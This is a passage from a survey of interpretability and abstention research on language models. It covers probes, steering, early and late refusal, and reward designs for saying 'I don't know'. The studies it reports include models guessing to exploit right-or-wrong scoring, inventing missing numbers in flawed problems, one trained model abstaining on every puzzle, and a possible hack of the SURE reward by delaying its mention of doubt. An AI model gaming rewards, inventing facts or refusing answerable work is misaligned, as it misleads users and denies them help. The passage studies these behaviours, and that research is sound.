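Han and colleagues do not generalise from either result, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed between them. The final answer is also easier for a probe to predict, since it stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing. To find the cause of the reversal, they tried to run two models on both tasks with one method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably in either model, so half of the comparison is missing. They treat this as a failure of the probes, which leaves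 open whether the hidden states contain the information.

In the half that worked, Qwen3.5-4B's final answer on MMLU was also easier to read than its next letter. The same model had shown the opposite on DecisionDepth, so a difference between models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the researchers wrote the rules for this run after an earlier training check had failed, and they present it as exploratory.

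None of this overturns the previous section's finding that answers to recall questions are readable early. On such questions, models seldom write the answer's letter before their conclusion, and Han and colleagues say that both sets of findings can be true.

### Information that is readable but hard to control

Addition is a good test of whether a model uses what a probe reads, because the correct intermediate steps are known. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so a 1 carries into the tens column. If a researcher could switch that carry off inside the model, the answer should change from 85 to 75.

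Dalton trained probes for carries in two versions of Olmo-3-7B, one from early in its post-training and one from the end. At the last prompt token, the probes identified the carry into a column 71% and 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction made the altered answer no more likely than pushing it in random directions. Dalton then used a method that learns which part of a hidden state to swap between two sums. Swapping that part produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the early version and 12.5% for the late one. Copying whole hidden states over eight tokens never produced it.

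The models may still use carries despite these failures. The information could be spread over more tokens and layers than Dalton changed, or take a form that a straight line through the hidden states can't capture. Still, a probe's success was a poor predictor of what an intervention could control.

A model may also use information for a purpose other than the one under study. In an exploratory test on DecisionDepth, Han and colleagues replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model wrote the other name next 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement.

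### Answers that do not last

Dalton's forced answers, described in the previous section, had rarely settled on the right total halfway through the working. At 80% of the way through, no more than 44% of traces had settled, whatever the digit length, the model that wrote the working or the model that read it. Dalton concludes that a variable can be readable without the model having committed to it.

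However, the two halves of that comparison concern different things. The probes could read carries, but they could read the digits of the total no better than guessing the most common digit, both at the end of the prompt and two-thirds of the way through the working. So the study has no case where later computation overturned a readable answer.

A small side experiment by Dalton comes closer. It used ten sums that both versions got right when they had to answer at once, but that the early version got wrong when it wrote out its working. When Dalton supplied that working, the early version repeated the wrong total on all ten sums and the late version on seven. Similarly, Cox and colleagues often reversed early answers by inserting a mistake into the reasoning. They describe these answers as held defeasibly, meaning that the model keeps them unless something in the text overrides them.

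The main practical consequence of an early decision is that an observer could stop reading at t and know the outcome. One could reasonably say that a model which changes its answer had still decided and later reversed the decision, but if "decided" is used that way, knowing the decision at t is not enough to know the outcome.

Forced answers have their own weakness, because the demand for an answer becomes part of the model's input. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which a user asks a model to secretly choose a number, then asks for it several questions later. A reply of "7" doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 earlier, since the final question itself produced a new hidden state. Likewise, a forced answer measures what the model would reply if interrupted, which may differ from anything it had already decided.

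### Moving a thought into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether a model can use a single hidden state from its reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve the word problems in GSM8K step by step, then gave it the same problems and told it to state only the answer. At the end of this second prompt, they replaced one hidden state with one from the reasoning and let the model continue. Without the replacement, the model answered 8.7% of the problems correctly. At least one replacement led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model had got wrong when reasoning step by step.

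That figure depends on a large search. A typical trace has almost 3,000 combinations of token and layer, and only one has to work. Averaged over problems, single replacements worked 20% of the time in early layers and 31% in middle ones, still well above 8.7%. When the researchers swapped the successful states for random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the replacements still worked, so most of the successes depend on what the state contains.

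The state often seems to make the model restart its reasoning instead of giving an answer directly. Replacements that led the model to write out full working succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that produced only a final answer. States from the first quarter of the trace worked best, as long as the model had room to write.

A recoverable answer probably doesn't show that the model has made a decision, because the right answer can be recovered in nearly all of the traces that the model went on to get wrong. It is more plausible that the states contain material from which the model can reach the right answer, and that the original run took another path.

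Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) strengthened the effect in a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, but their result is harder to interpret. For each question, they sorted the hidden states from the model's reasoning by whether they led to the right answer. They averaged each group, subtracted half of the "failed" average from the "successful" one, and turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Across 25 tasks, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% it reached with written reasoning. But sorting the states required the answer key, so the direction may partly supply the answer. Using one direction averaged over all of a task's questions left accuracy at 46%. The experiment shows that a suitable hidden state exists for most questions, but not that the model had already reached it.

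### What steering adds

Steering seems to provide the missing causal evidence. Steering along the probe directions that Cox and colleagues used flipped answers more often than steering along random directions of the same length. Some of the steered replies stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. In one, a Gemma model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues argue that steering must have affected the answer by some route other than the written reasoning.

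The steered replies also show signs of damage. A judge model found that 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered replies had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, a probe predicted the answers to the anachronism task with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction changed almost nothing. Cox and colleagues accept that predicting the answer and having a causal effect on it are necessary but not sufficient for a direction to represent a decision.

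A direction can change a model's choice even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions at one layer can have equivalent effects on behaviour, so changing the behaviour with one of them doesn't show that the model uses that one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, although other researchers dispute their interpretation.

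Another warning sign is a steering vector that works only when it is unusually large. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied two effective steering vectors, one that made Qwen put verbs into the past tense and one that made Llama translate into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change in the hidden state when the model does the task unsteered. They had almost no effect when shrunk to that size.

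A larger effect isn't better evidence either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared replacing a whole hidden state with replacing only a part that an algorithm had chosen for its effect. In one small model, the part moved the output three times as far as the whole. Since the effects of separate parts approximately add up, the rest of the state must have pushed the other way:

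3 + (−2) = 1

The excess comes largely from training the algorithm to maximise the effect, so it reveals little about what the network does when left alone.

Removing a direction comes closer to testing whether the model normally uses it. When Li and colleagues removed the direction for the answer token from the hidden states, the answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in up to 55% of cases. But a model needs that direction to write the token, so this effect doesn't show that it had chosen the answer earlier.

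Shih and colleagues also provide an example of more convincing evidence. They trained a model to update a hidden state after each move in a series and write down the new state each time. They then altered the internal value behind one written state, leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses that value, it should apply the next move to the altered state, just as someone whose running total was secretly changed from 3 to 5 would get 7 after adding 2. The model did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for control edits. An equivalent test for decisions would alter the early answer by a natural amount, then check that the later reasoning and final reply build on the altered answer.

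None of these studies establishes all four premises for the same model and task.

| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the answer at time t | Accuracy above chance on new questions, with control tasks and shuffled labels at their expected levels | High accuracy on the training examples |
| The prediction has no simpler source | Better results than text-only classifiers, and a separate probe for the next word at the same position | A high score just before the model writes the answer |
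| The model uses the information | Natural-sized edits that later steps build on, and removal that disrupts the choice but not the ability to write it | A large steering vector that flips the answer |
| Later computation does not overturn it | Forced answers and free continuations that stay the same from t onwards | One early forced answer that matches the final one |

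## How early and late refusals compare in accuracy

An abstention is an early refusal if the model immediately replies "I don't know" to the award question, and a late refusal if it first reasons about the question or drafts the answer "John Hopfield". A late refusal can draw on more information, but it takes longer, and the extra reasoning may raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

### Scoring a refusal

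A refusal contains no answer to grade. To count the correct answers lost by refusing, a researcher can force the model to answer every question it refused and grade the results. The model should be allowed to reason as much as usual, or the count will be too low.

Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer all of them.

| | Early refusal | Late refusal |
|---|---|---|
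| Questions refused | 300 | 250 |
| Refused questions it would have got right | 90 | 40 |
| Right answers given | 510 | 560 |
| Wrong answers given | 190 | 190 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 72.9% | 74.7% |

Late refusal is clearly better here, even though the accuracies differ by less than two points. Both policies prevent 210 wrong answers, but early refusal loses 50 more right answers. Accuracy on answered questions can also overstate how good a policy is, because a model could get close to 100% by answering only its ten easiest questions. A fair comparison keeps either the number of refusals or the number of wrong answers the same for both policies.

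Late refusal also takes more time, since the model drafts 1,000 answers instead of 700. *HARISSA* combines these costs in one formula:

cost = wrong answers + λ × seconds of delay + μ × questions passed to a person

Here λ is the penalty for a second's delay and μ is the penalty for a refusal, both measured in wrong answers. If each answer takes t seconds, late refusal has the lower total penalty in the example when 50μ > 300λt, or μ > 6λt. The study, which tested a single small model, treats one point of accuracy as worth 10 seconds of delay per question, which makes λ 0.001. The model took about 10 seconds to answer a medical exam question directly and 81 seconds with a chain of thought. With these values, late refusal would have the lower total penalty if a refusal counted as more than 6% of a wrong answer when the model answers directly, or more than 49% when it uses a chain of thought.

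### Comparisons on the same questions

Few studies measure confidence before and after answering on the same questions. *HARISSA* did so with Qwen 3.5 4B on two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA) and a set of general reasoning tasks (BBH), all multiple-choice. One probe used the model's internal state at the last prompt token, and another used its state at the last token of the answer. A separate classifier used only the question's text. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether the answer was right. The last column gives the later probe's AUROC after the model was trained to encode correctness in both states.

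| Questions and type of reply | Question text | Last prompt token | End of answer | End of answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.716 | 0.840 |
| MedQA, chain of thought | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.680 | 0.759 |
| MedMCQA, chain of thought | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| BBH, direct | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.914 |
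| BBH, chain of thought | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.928 |

The later probe did better in every row, even without the special training, but its lead varied a lot. On BBH, the gap without that training was only about 0.02, and the question's text predicted errors almost as well as the early hidden state did. On MedQA, the early probe was weak, and the finished answer helped much more. Even the "direct" replies, which averaged 565 tokens on MedQA, contained some working because the prompt asked for a short analysis before the option letter.

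The text classifier is a fair baseline for the early probe but not for the late one, because it had no access to the answers. However, the study also compared *HARISSA* with a system that scores the text of finished answers. To reach about the same accuracy on MedQA, that system had to send 75% of questions to the slow chain of thought, compared with 29% for *HARISSA*.

*HARISSA* passes a question to a person when the late probe scores the answer too low. The model has already answered by then, so it is easy to work out how many right answers the refusals withhold. On MedQA, the single-model version refused 8.7% of questions, and wrong answers fell from 14.3% of all questions to 9.7%. The refusals therefore removed wrong answers on 4.6% of questions and right answers on 4.1%. On BBH, it refused 4.2% of questions, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. The study has no matching figures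 for early refusal, because a low early score only moves the question to a slower method or a larger model.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-8B. Two small networks read the model's hidden states, one before the response and one after it, to predict whether the answer would be correct. On maths problems, the early network had an AUROC of 0.785 and the late one 0.884. On the factual questions of HonestyBench, the figures were 0.650 and 0.725. The early estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the late one took one to four minutes on the maths problems. The two networks had different training targets, so the response may not account for the whole gap.

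Better training can give an early probe part of the late probe's advantage. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) first trained a probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trained a second probe to predict the first one's output from the state before the answer. Across five open models, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.696 for an ordinary early probe, 0.731 for the second probe and 0.756 for the late probe. The second probe still received only information from before the answer, so ordinary early probes evidently leave some of that information unused.

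The pattern for stated confidence is less regular. In *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence as a percentage before solving each problem and again after seeing their own answer. On trivia, the AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.656 to 0.703 for Claude, but both increases were within the margin of error. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791 on maths and fell from 0.767 to 0.695 on logic puzzles. The experiment capped replies at 450 tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

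Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give both ratings. They scored the first against the share of the model's attempts that succeeded, and the second against whether its particular answer was correct. On questions unlike its training data, the model's confidence changed only slightly between the two ratings, rising by an average of 5 points when the answer was right and falling by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

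These five studies show that late signals usually rank answers better than early ones, so late refusals are probably more accurate. But none of the studies tests both early and late refusals and then forces the model to answer the questions it refused, so they don't measure how many right answers each policy would lose.

### How confidence changes along a chain of thought

Even if reasoning helps a model rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence, its refusals may not improve if reasoning also raises its confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above 0.50, and it has a confidence of 0.60 in a right answer and 0.40 in a wrong one. It gives the right answer and withholds the wrong one. If reasoning adds 0.15 to both, the right answer still ranks higher, but the model now gives both.

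*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked a Qwen model as it worked through maths problems with images. The probability of its eventual answer rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts were in scientific statements. On climate statements, its overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% when it was allowed up to 384 tokens of reasoning.

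*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that calibration error grew with more reasoning on questions that models got wrong at every reasoning level. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers. From the lowest to the highest reasoning level, the error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a simple explanation of how confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same. If a model never drops its first hypothesis, its later text will mostly agree with that hypothesis. Confidence based on this agreement will rise, although the chance of being right was fixed at the start. Models sometimes change their answers, so the assumption that they keep their first hypothesis is too strong for a whole chain of thought. It fits the text after the commitment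 boundary much better.

Whether early or late refusals are more accurate depends on the task. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on problems with many solutions. On such problems, a model that keeps working can find solutions it had missed, which is a good reason to doubt that its first list was complete.

Extra reasoning seems riskier for recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer thinking led models to attempt more questions and give more false answers. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. If it had stopped at "maybe", it would have had a better basis for refusing.

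### Why reasoning models abstain less

AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was also lower on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets most.

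They then gave one of these models, s1.1, reasoning budgets from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose with the budget, but its abstention did not improve on grade-school problems with missing information and got worse on UMWP, another set of unanswerable maths problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The researchers suspect that training rewards definite answers, and in checkpoints from another model, the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers did reduce abstention.

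Models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers. But when the automated judge read the reasoning as well, it also found more abstentions on answerable questions. Some hedging is normal before a good answer, so a model that refused as soon as it expressed doubt would refuse too often.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer open models have the same weakness. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on four sets of flawed maths problems. With no instruction about abstaining, the models declined to answer between 0.5% and 9% of the problems on average.

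### Detecting a flaw and answering anyway

A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that a question is flawed, or because it detects the flaw and answers anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to distinguish these two causes in five reasoning models. They gave the models 1,000 maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

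The researchers interrupted these failed attempts at many points and demanded an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at one or more of the interruptions. A linear probe gave similar evidence. Its accuracy at separating answerable from unanswerable problems rose steadily during the reasoning and exceeded 80% by the end for most models.

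The title's "err knowingly" is a bit strong. Repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say "I don't know", and it might also say so halfway through a problem that it would go on to solve. When the researchers asked why each problem was unanswerable, many of the models' explanations were correct, but asking for an explanation revealed that the problem had a flaw. The probe has no text-only baseline, so late in the reasoning it could be detecting written remarks about missing information. Liu and colleagues also found that models had less confidence in "I don't know" during failed attempts than during successful ones, so many failures may involve a weak suspicion that the model does not act on rather than a settled judgment.

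Liu and colleagues monitored the hidden states for signs that the model had detected a flaw in the problem, then intervened to encourage it to abstain. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate on flawed problems rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. For a version of Llama 8B trained on R1's reasoning, abstention rose from 17% to 61%, and accuracy fell by about one point.

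### Stopping partway through

Xie and colleagues developed a method for stopping a model midway through its reasoning, using only the text of that reasoning. They compared reasoning about sound and flawed problems and extracted 102 phrases that are typical when the problem is flawed, such as "impossible to determine". Their method counts these phrases every 250 tokens and stops the model when there are too many. The developer can then make the model abstain or ask the user for the missing information.

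What counts as too many depends on how often the phrases occur when the model works on sound problems. One rule uses the average gap μ between phrases on those problems (unrelated to the refusal cost above) and the standard deviation σ of the gaps. If N phrases have appeared after t tokens, the score is

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 200 tokens. After 1,000 tokens on a sound problem, the model should have produced about 5 phrases. If it has produced 12, Z is 7 / √5, or about 3.1. With a 5% limit on false stops and eight planned checks, the threshold is about 2.5, so the model stops. The 5% is approximate because the calculation treats the gaps and the checks as independent, and they are not.

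The other rule, Maxwise, avoids these assumptions. It divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens at each check and records the highest value in each reasoning trace. With 99 sound problems for calibration and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded values. If a new sound problem resembles the calibration problems, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

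| Maths problems | Sound problems stopped | Flawed problems stopped | Tokens saved on flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 48.7% | 41.1% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| MMLU maths | 2.6% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

These are Maxwise's results averaged over the 12 models. Maxwise stopped fewer flawed problems in UMWP because many replies ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

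Xie and colleagues also compared the rules with Liu and colleagues' probe. On Qwen3-14B, the probe caught more of the flawed problems in MiP and MMLU, but it wrongly stopped about 40% of the sound ones, compared with about 6% for Maxwise. Both methods used thresholds set on easier grade-school problems, and the probe did much better on problems closer to those.

Stopping a sound problem loses a right answer only if the model would have solved it, so the share of sound problems stopped does not measure how many right answers are lost. If the model would have got the problem wrong, stopping may be the better outcome. The study does not report how many right answers each rule loses, which could be measured by forcing the model to finish the stopped problems.

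### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

No answer to an unanswerable question can be correct, so refusing the question early loses no correct answers and saves the time spent reasoning. Early refusal loses correct answers only when the model mistakes an answerable question for an unanswerable one.

Some unanswerable questions are easy to recognise at once. A model doesn't have to attempt "Who will receive the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2050?" to see that it can't be answered, and the best models in AbstentionBench were almost perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows. But when a maths problem lacks a condition, a model may not notice until it needs the missing number. The rising accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probe suggests that some reasoning helps with such problems, although a model that keeps going may invent the number.

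The 2010 award question has an answer, but if a model without search didn't learn it in training, long reasoning can't supply it. A short draft, however, gives the model a name to check. For questions like this, the best time to refuse may be just after a draft and before a long chain of thought, though none of these studies tests that directly.

Early refusal is riskier when the model could work out the answer. *HARISSA*'s small model got 78.8% of MedQA questions right when it answered directly and 86.2% with a chain of thought. If it had refused every question it was likely to get wrong when answering directly, it would have refused some that it could have solved by reasoning.

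The mix of questions in a test can determine whether early or late refusal looks better. If most of the unanswerable questions are about the future, early refusal will look both efficient and accurate, even if the same model is poor at recognising which facts it never learned.

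## Whether training should make the model abstain sooner

Training can change whether a model abstains and how much it writes before abstaining. Getting the model to abstain at all has to come first, because it won't learn to abstain if doing so doesn't increase its reward.

### The incentive to guess

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" can never score better than a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such tests help explain why models still hallucinate. They had made the same argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

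Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess on a question with four options earns 0.25 points on average. Some benchmarks with such questions also supply training data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. If the program uses the benchmark's own scoring, training directly favours guessing.

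A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × L = (1 + L) × q − L

This is above zero only when q > L / (1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, with L = 2 it is 67%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose printing the threshold and the penalty in every test question, much as some school exams do. (Their own list pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

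### What waiting is worth

The threshold determines whether a model should answer at a given moment, but not when it should make that choice, because reasoning can change q.

When L = 2, a model with a 0.6 chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average by answering now, so it should abstain and earn 0. Suppose instead that the model reasons first, and that reasoning moves its chance of being right to 0.9 or 0.3, equally often.

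| Chance after reasoning | Average score for answering | Average score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.1 | 0 |

A model that answers only in the first case earns 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A model that answers in both earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 1.1 = −0.2, the same as guessing at the start. A model that wrongly answers in a share s of the bad cases earns 0.35 − 0.55s, which reaches zero when s is about 0.64. So waiting for the late judgment can be worthwhile even if that judgment is far from perfect, as long as the reasoning takes little time and computing. If the extra time and computing are worth more than 0.35 points, the model should abstain at once.

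Waiting is worthless if no likely outcome would take the model past the threshold. If L were 10 in this example, the threshold would be 91%, and even the good case would stay below it. Waiting is also worthless for questions with no answer, whatever the penalty, and for most facts the model never learned. On a maths problem, reasoning may raise the average chance above 0.6, which makes waiting worth more than 0.35.

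### Penalising wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first told eleven leading models about the penalty in the prompt. The models rarely abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points. The researchers then added the penalty to training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation.

They trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, with a different penalty L for each copy. With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and almost never abstained. With L = 1, it got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5%, and got about 3% wrong. Abstentions were much more common on the harder puzzles.

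With L = 20, the model learned to abstain on everything. It probably got stuck there because once every sampled reply is an abstention, they all earn 0, so training no longer reinforces any reply over another. With L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles partway through training, but the rate later fell to about 10%.

The following results are for a larger Qwen model on harder maths problems. The share of right answers in the last row comes from subtracting the other two figures from 100%.

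| Penalty L in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 was a good trade: it removed nearly half of the wrong answers and only one point of right ones. The penalty of 10 removed about 26 points of right answers and fewer than 9 points of wrong ones, so about three-quarters of the answers it removed would have been right. Whether a model refuses too often depends on how bad its errors are. At L = 10, the threshold for answering is a 91% chance of being right, so a model with a 75% chance should decline.

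The puzzles also provide some evidence for waiting. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the L = 1 model again whenever it abstained, for up to 64 attempts in total. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The model could therefore solve most of the puzzles it had declined, so many of its abstentions must have reflected a failed attempt at a puzzle within its ability. A judgment made at the last prompt token could not have distinguished the attempts that would fail from those that would succeed.

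### One model for many thresholds

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical, since the same user may want a cautious answer to a medical question and a quick guess at a quiz question. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model, varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

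*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar failure in earlier work to how GRPO, a common training algorithm, rescales scores. GRPO takes the scores of several replies to one question, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose half of the replies are right and half are wrong. With L = 1, the scores are +1 and −1. With L = 9, they are +1 and −9, which become +5 and −5 after subtracting the average. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

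He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then have dominated training, so they gradually scaled down all the scores for high thresholds. This leaves the threshold unchanged because the reward and the penalty are multiplied by the same number. Their explanation may not cover the weak result of Mohamadi and colleagues, who used a variant of GRPO without the division in at least their puzzle experiments.

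The repair worked in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still short of the 90% requested.

Most of the shortfall came from obscure facts. He and colleagues measured the shortfall as how far accuracy fell below the requested level, averaged over all levels and counted as zero wherever the model met the target. For a larger model with 30 billion parameters, it was 0.1 points when they pooled all questions, but 37 points on SimpleQA Verified, a refined version of the test that supplied the award question. They had trained the model on maths and questions that combine facts from several documents. Learning when to decline such questions evidently did not teach it to recognise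 when it had never learned a fact.

Another option is to train the confidence estimate and keep the threshold outside the model. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model gives an answer with a confidence p, and a separate rule withholds the answer if p is too low. One version of the reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. At q = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.9 gives 0.27. Anyone can then change the threshold without retraining the model. But the model has to write an answer every time, so withholding it saves no computation.

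### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reinforced Hesitation penalises replies that exceed a length limit, but below that limit a model gets the same reward whether it abstains after ten words or a thousand. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) added a reward for stopping. They studied questions that lack necessary information, such as a school maths problem with one number removed, and other questions from AbstentionBench.

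A second language model read the reasoning models' reasoning sentence by sentence and marked the first sentence that mentioned missing information. At most about 25% of the reasoning came before that point. The reasoning models kept writing even though the prompt instructed them to stop as soon as they found that information was missing. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

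The 25% figure is probably low as an estimate of when the models reach a firm judgment. The prompt warned them that information might be missing, so an early mention could be little more than a response to the warning. The measure is also sensitive to false alarms because it depends on the first sentence marked. If the second model wrongly marked one harmless sentence in ten, the chance of a false alarm within the first ten sentences would be 65%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a probe for unanswerable problems kept improving until the end of the reasoning, so a model's first doubt may be much weaker than its last.

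The reward, called SURE, is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is zero.

Suppose a model notes in sentence 10 that a number is missing, writes 40 sentences and then abstains. It earns 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it abstains at sentence 12 instead, it earns about 0.92. If it writes all 40 sentences and invents the number, it earns 0.125, but if it invents the number without mentioning the gap, it earns 0.5. A justified abstention always earns more than 0.5, so the best policy is still to notice the gap and stop. However, a wrong answer earns more when the model never mentions its doubt.

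A model could also raise its score by delaying its first mention of a gap, which would increase k. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no sign of this. In the models with about 4 billion parameters, the first mention stayed at roughly the same point and the text after it got shorter. In the one 8-billion-parameter model, the first mention came earlier. SURE therefore taught most of the models to act sooner after detecting a gap, but not to detect it sooner.

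The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's abstract gives an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, while the main text gives 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

The researchers compared SURE with two simpler rewards, one for correctness alone and one that also subtracts a little for every token beyond a minimum length. The first two columns below show results for the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises. The last column is an average over all four models and both sets of questions.

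| Reward | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right | Reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 72% | 1,261 |
| Correctness only | 85% | 69% | 1,170 |
| Correctness and length | 84% | 64% | 243 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model abstain more than SURE did here, and it barely reduced length. So the improvement in abstention doesn't depend on making the model stop sooner. SURE mainly saves tokens, and it lowers accuracy less than a plain length penalty does.

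Even that advantage may not last as training continues. On school maths problems, an early SURE checkpoint of Qwen3-4B got 95% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 77% of the unanswerable ones. By the end of training, it got 76% right and abstained on 73%. The other two 4-billion-parameter models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy over the same period, though they abstained slightly more. A developer using this reward would do well to stop training early.

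### Judging the question before solving it

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Judge-Then-Solve, a method that makes the model start its reasoning by checking what the question provides, looking for gaps and writing a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before attempting a solution. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain.

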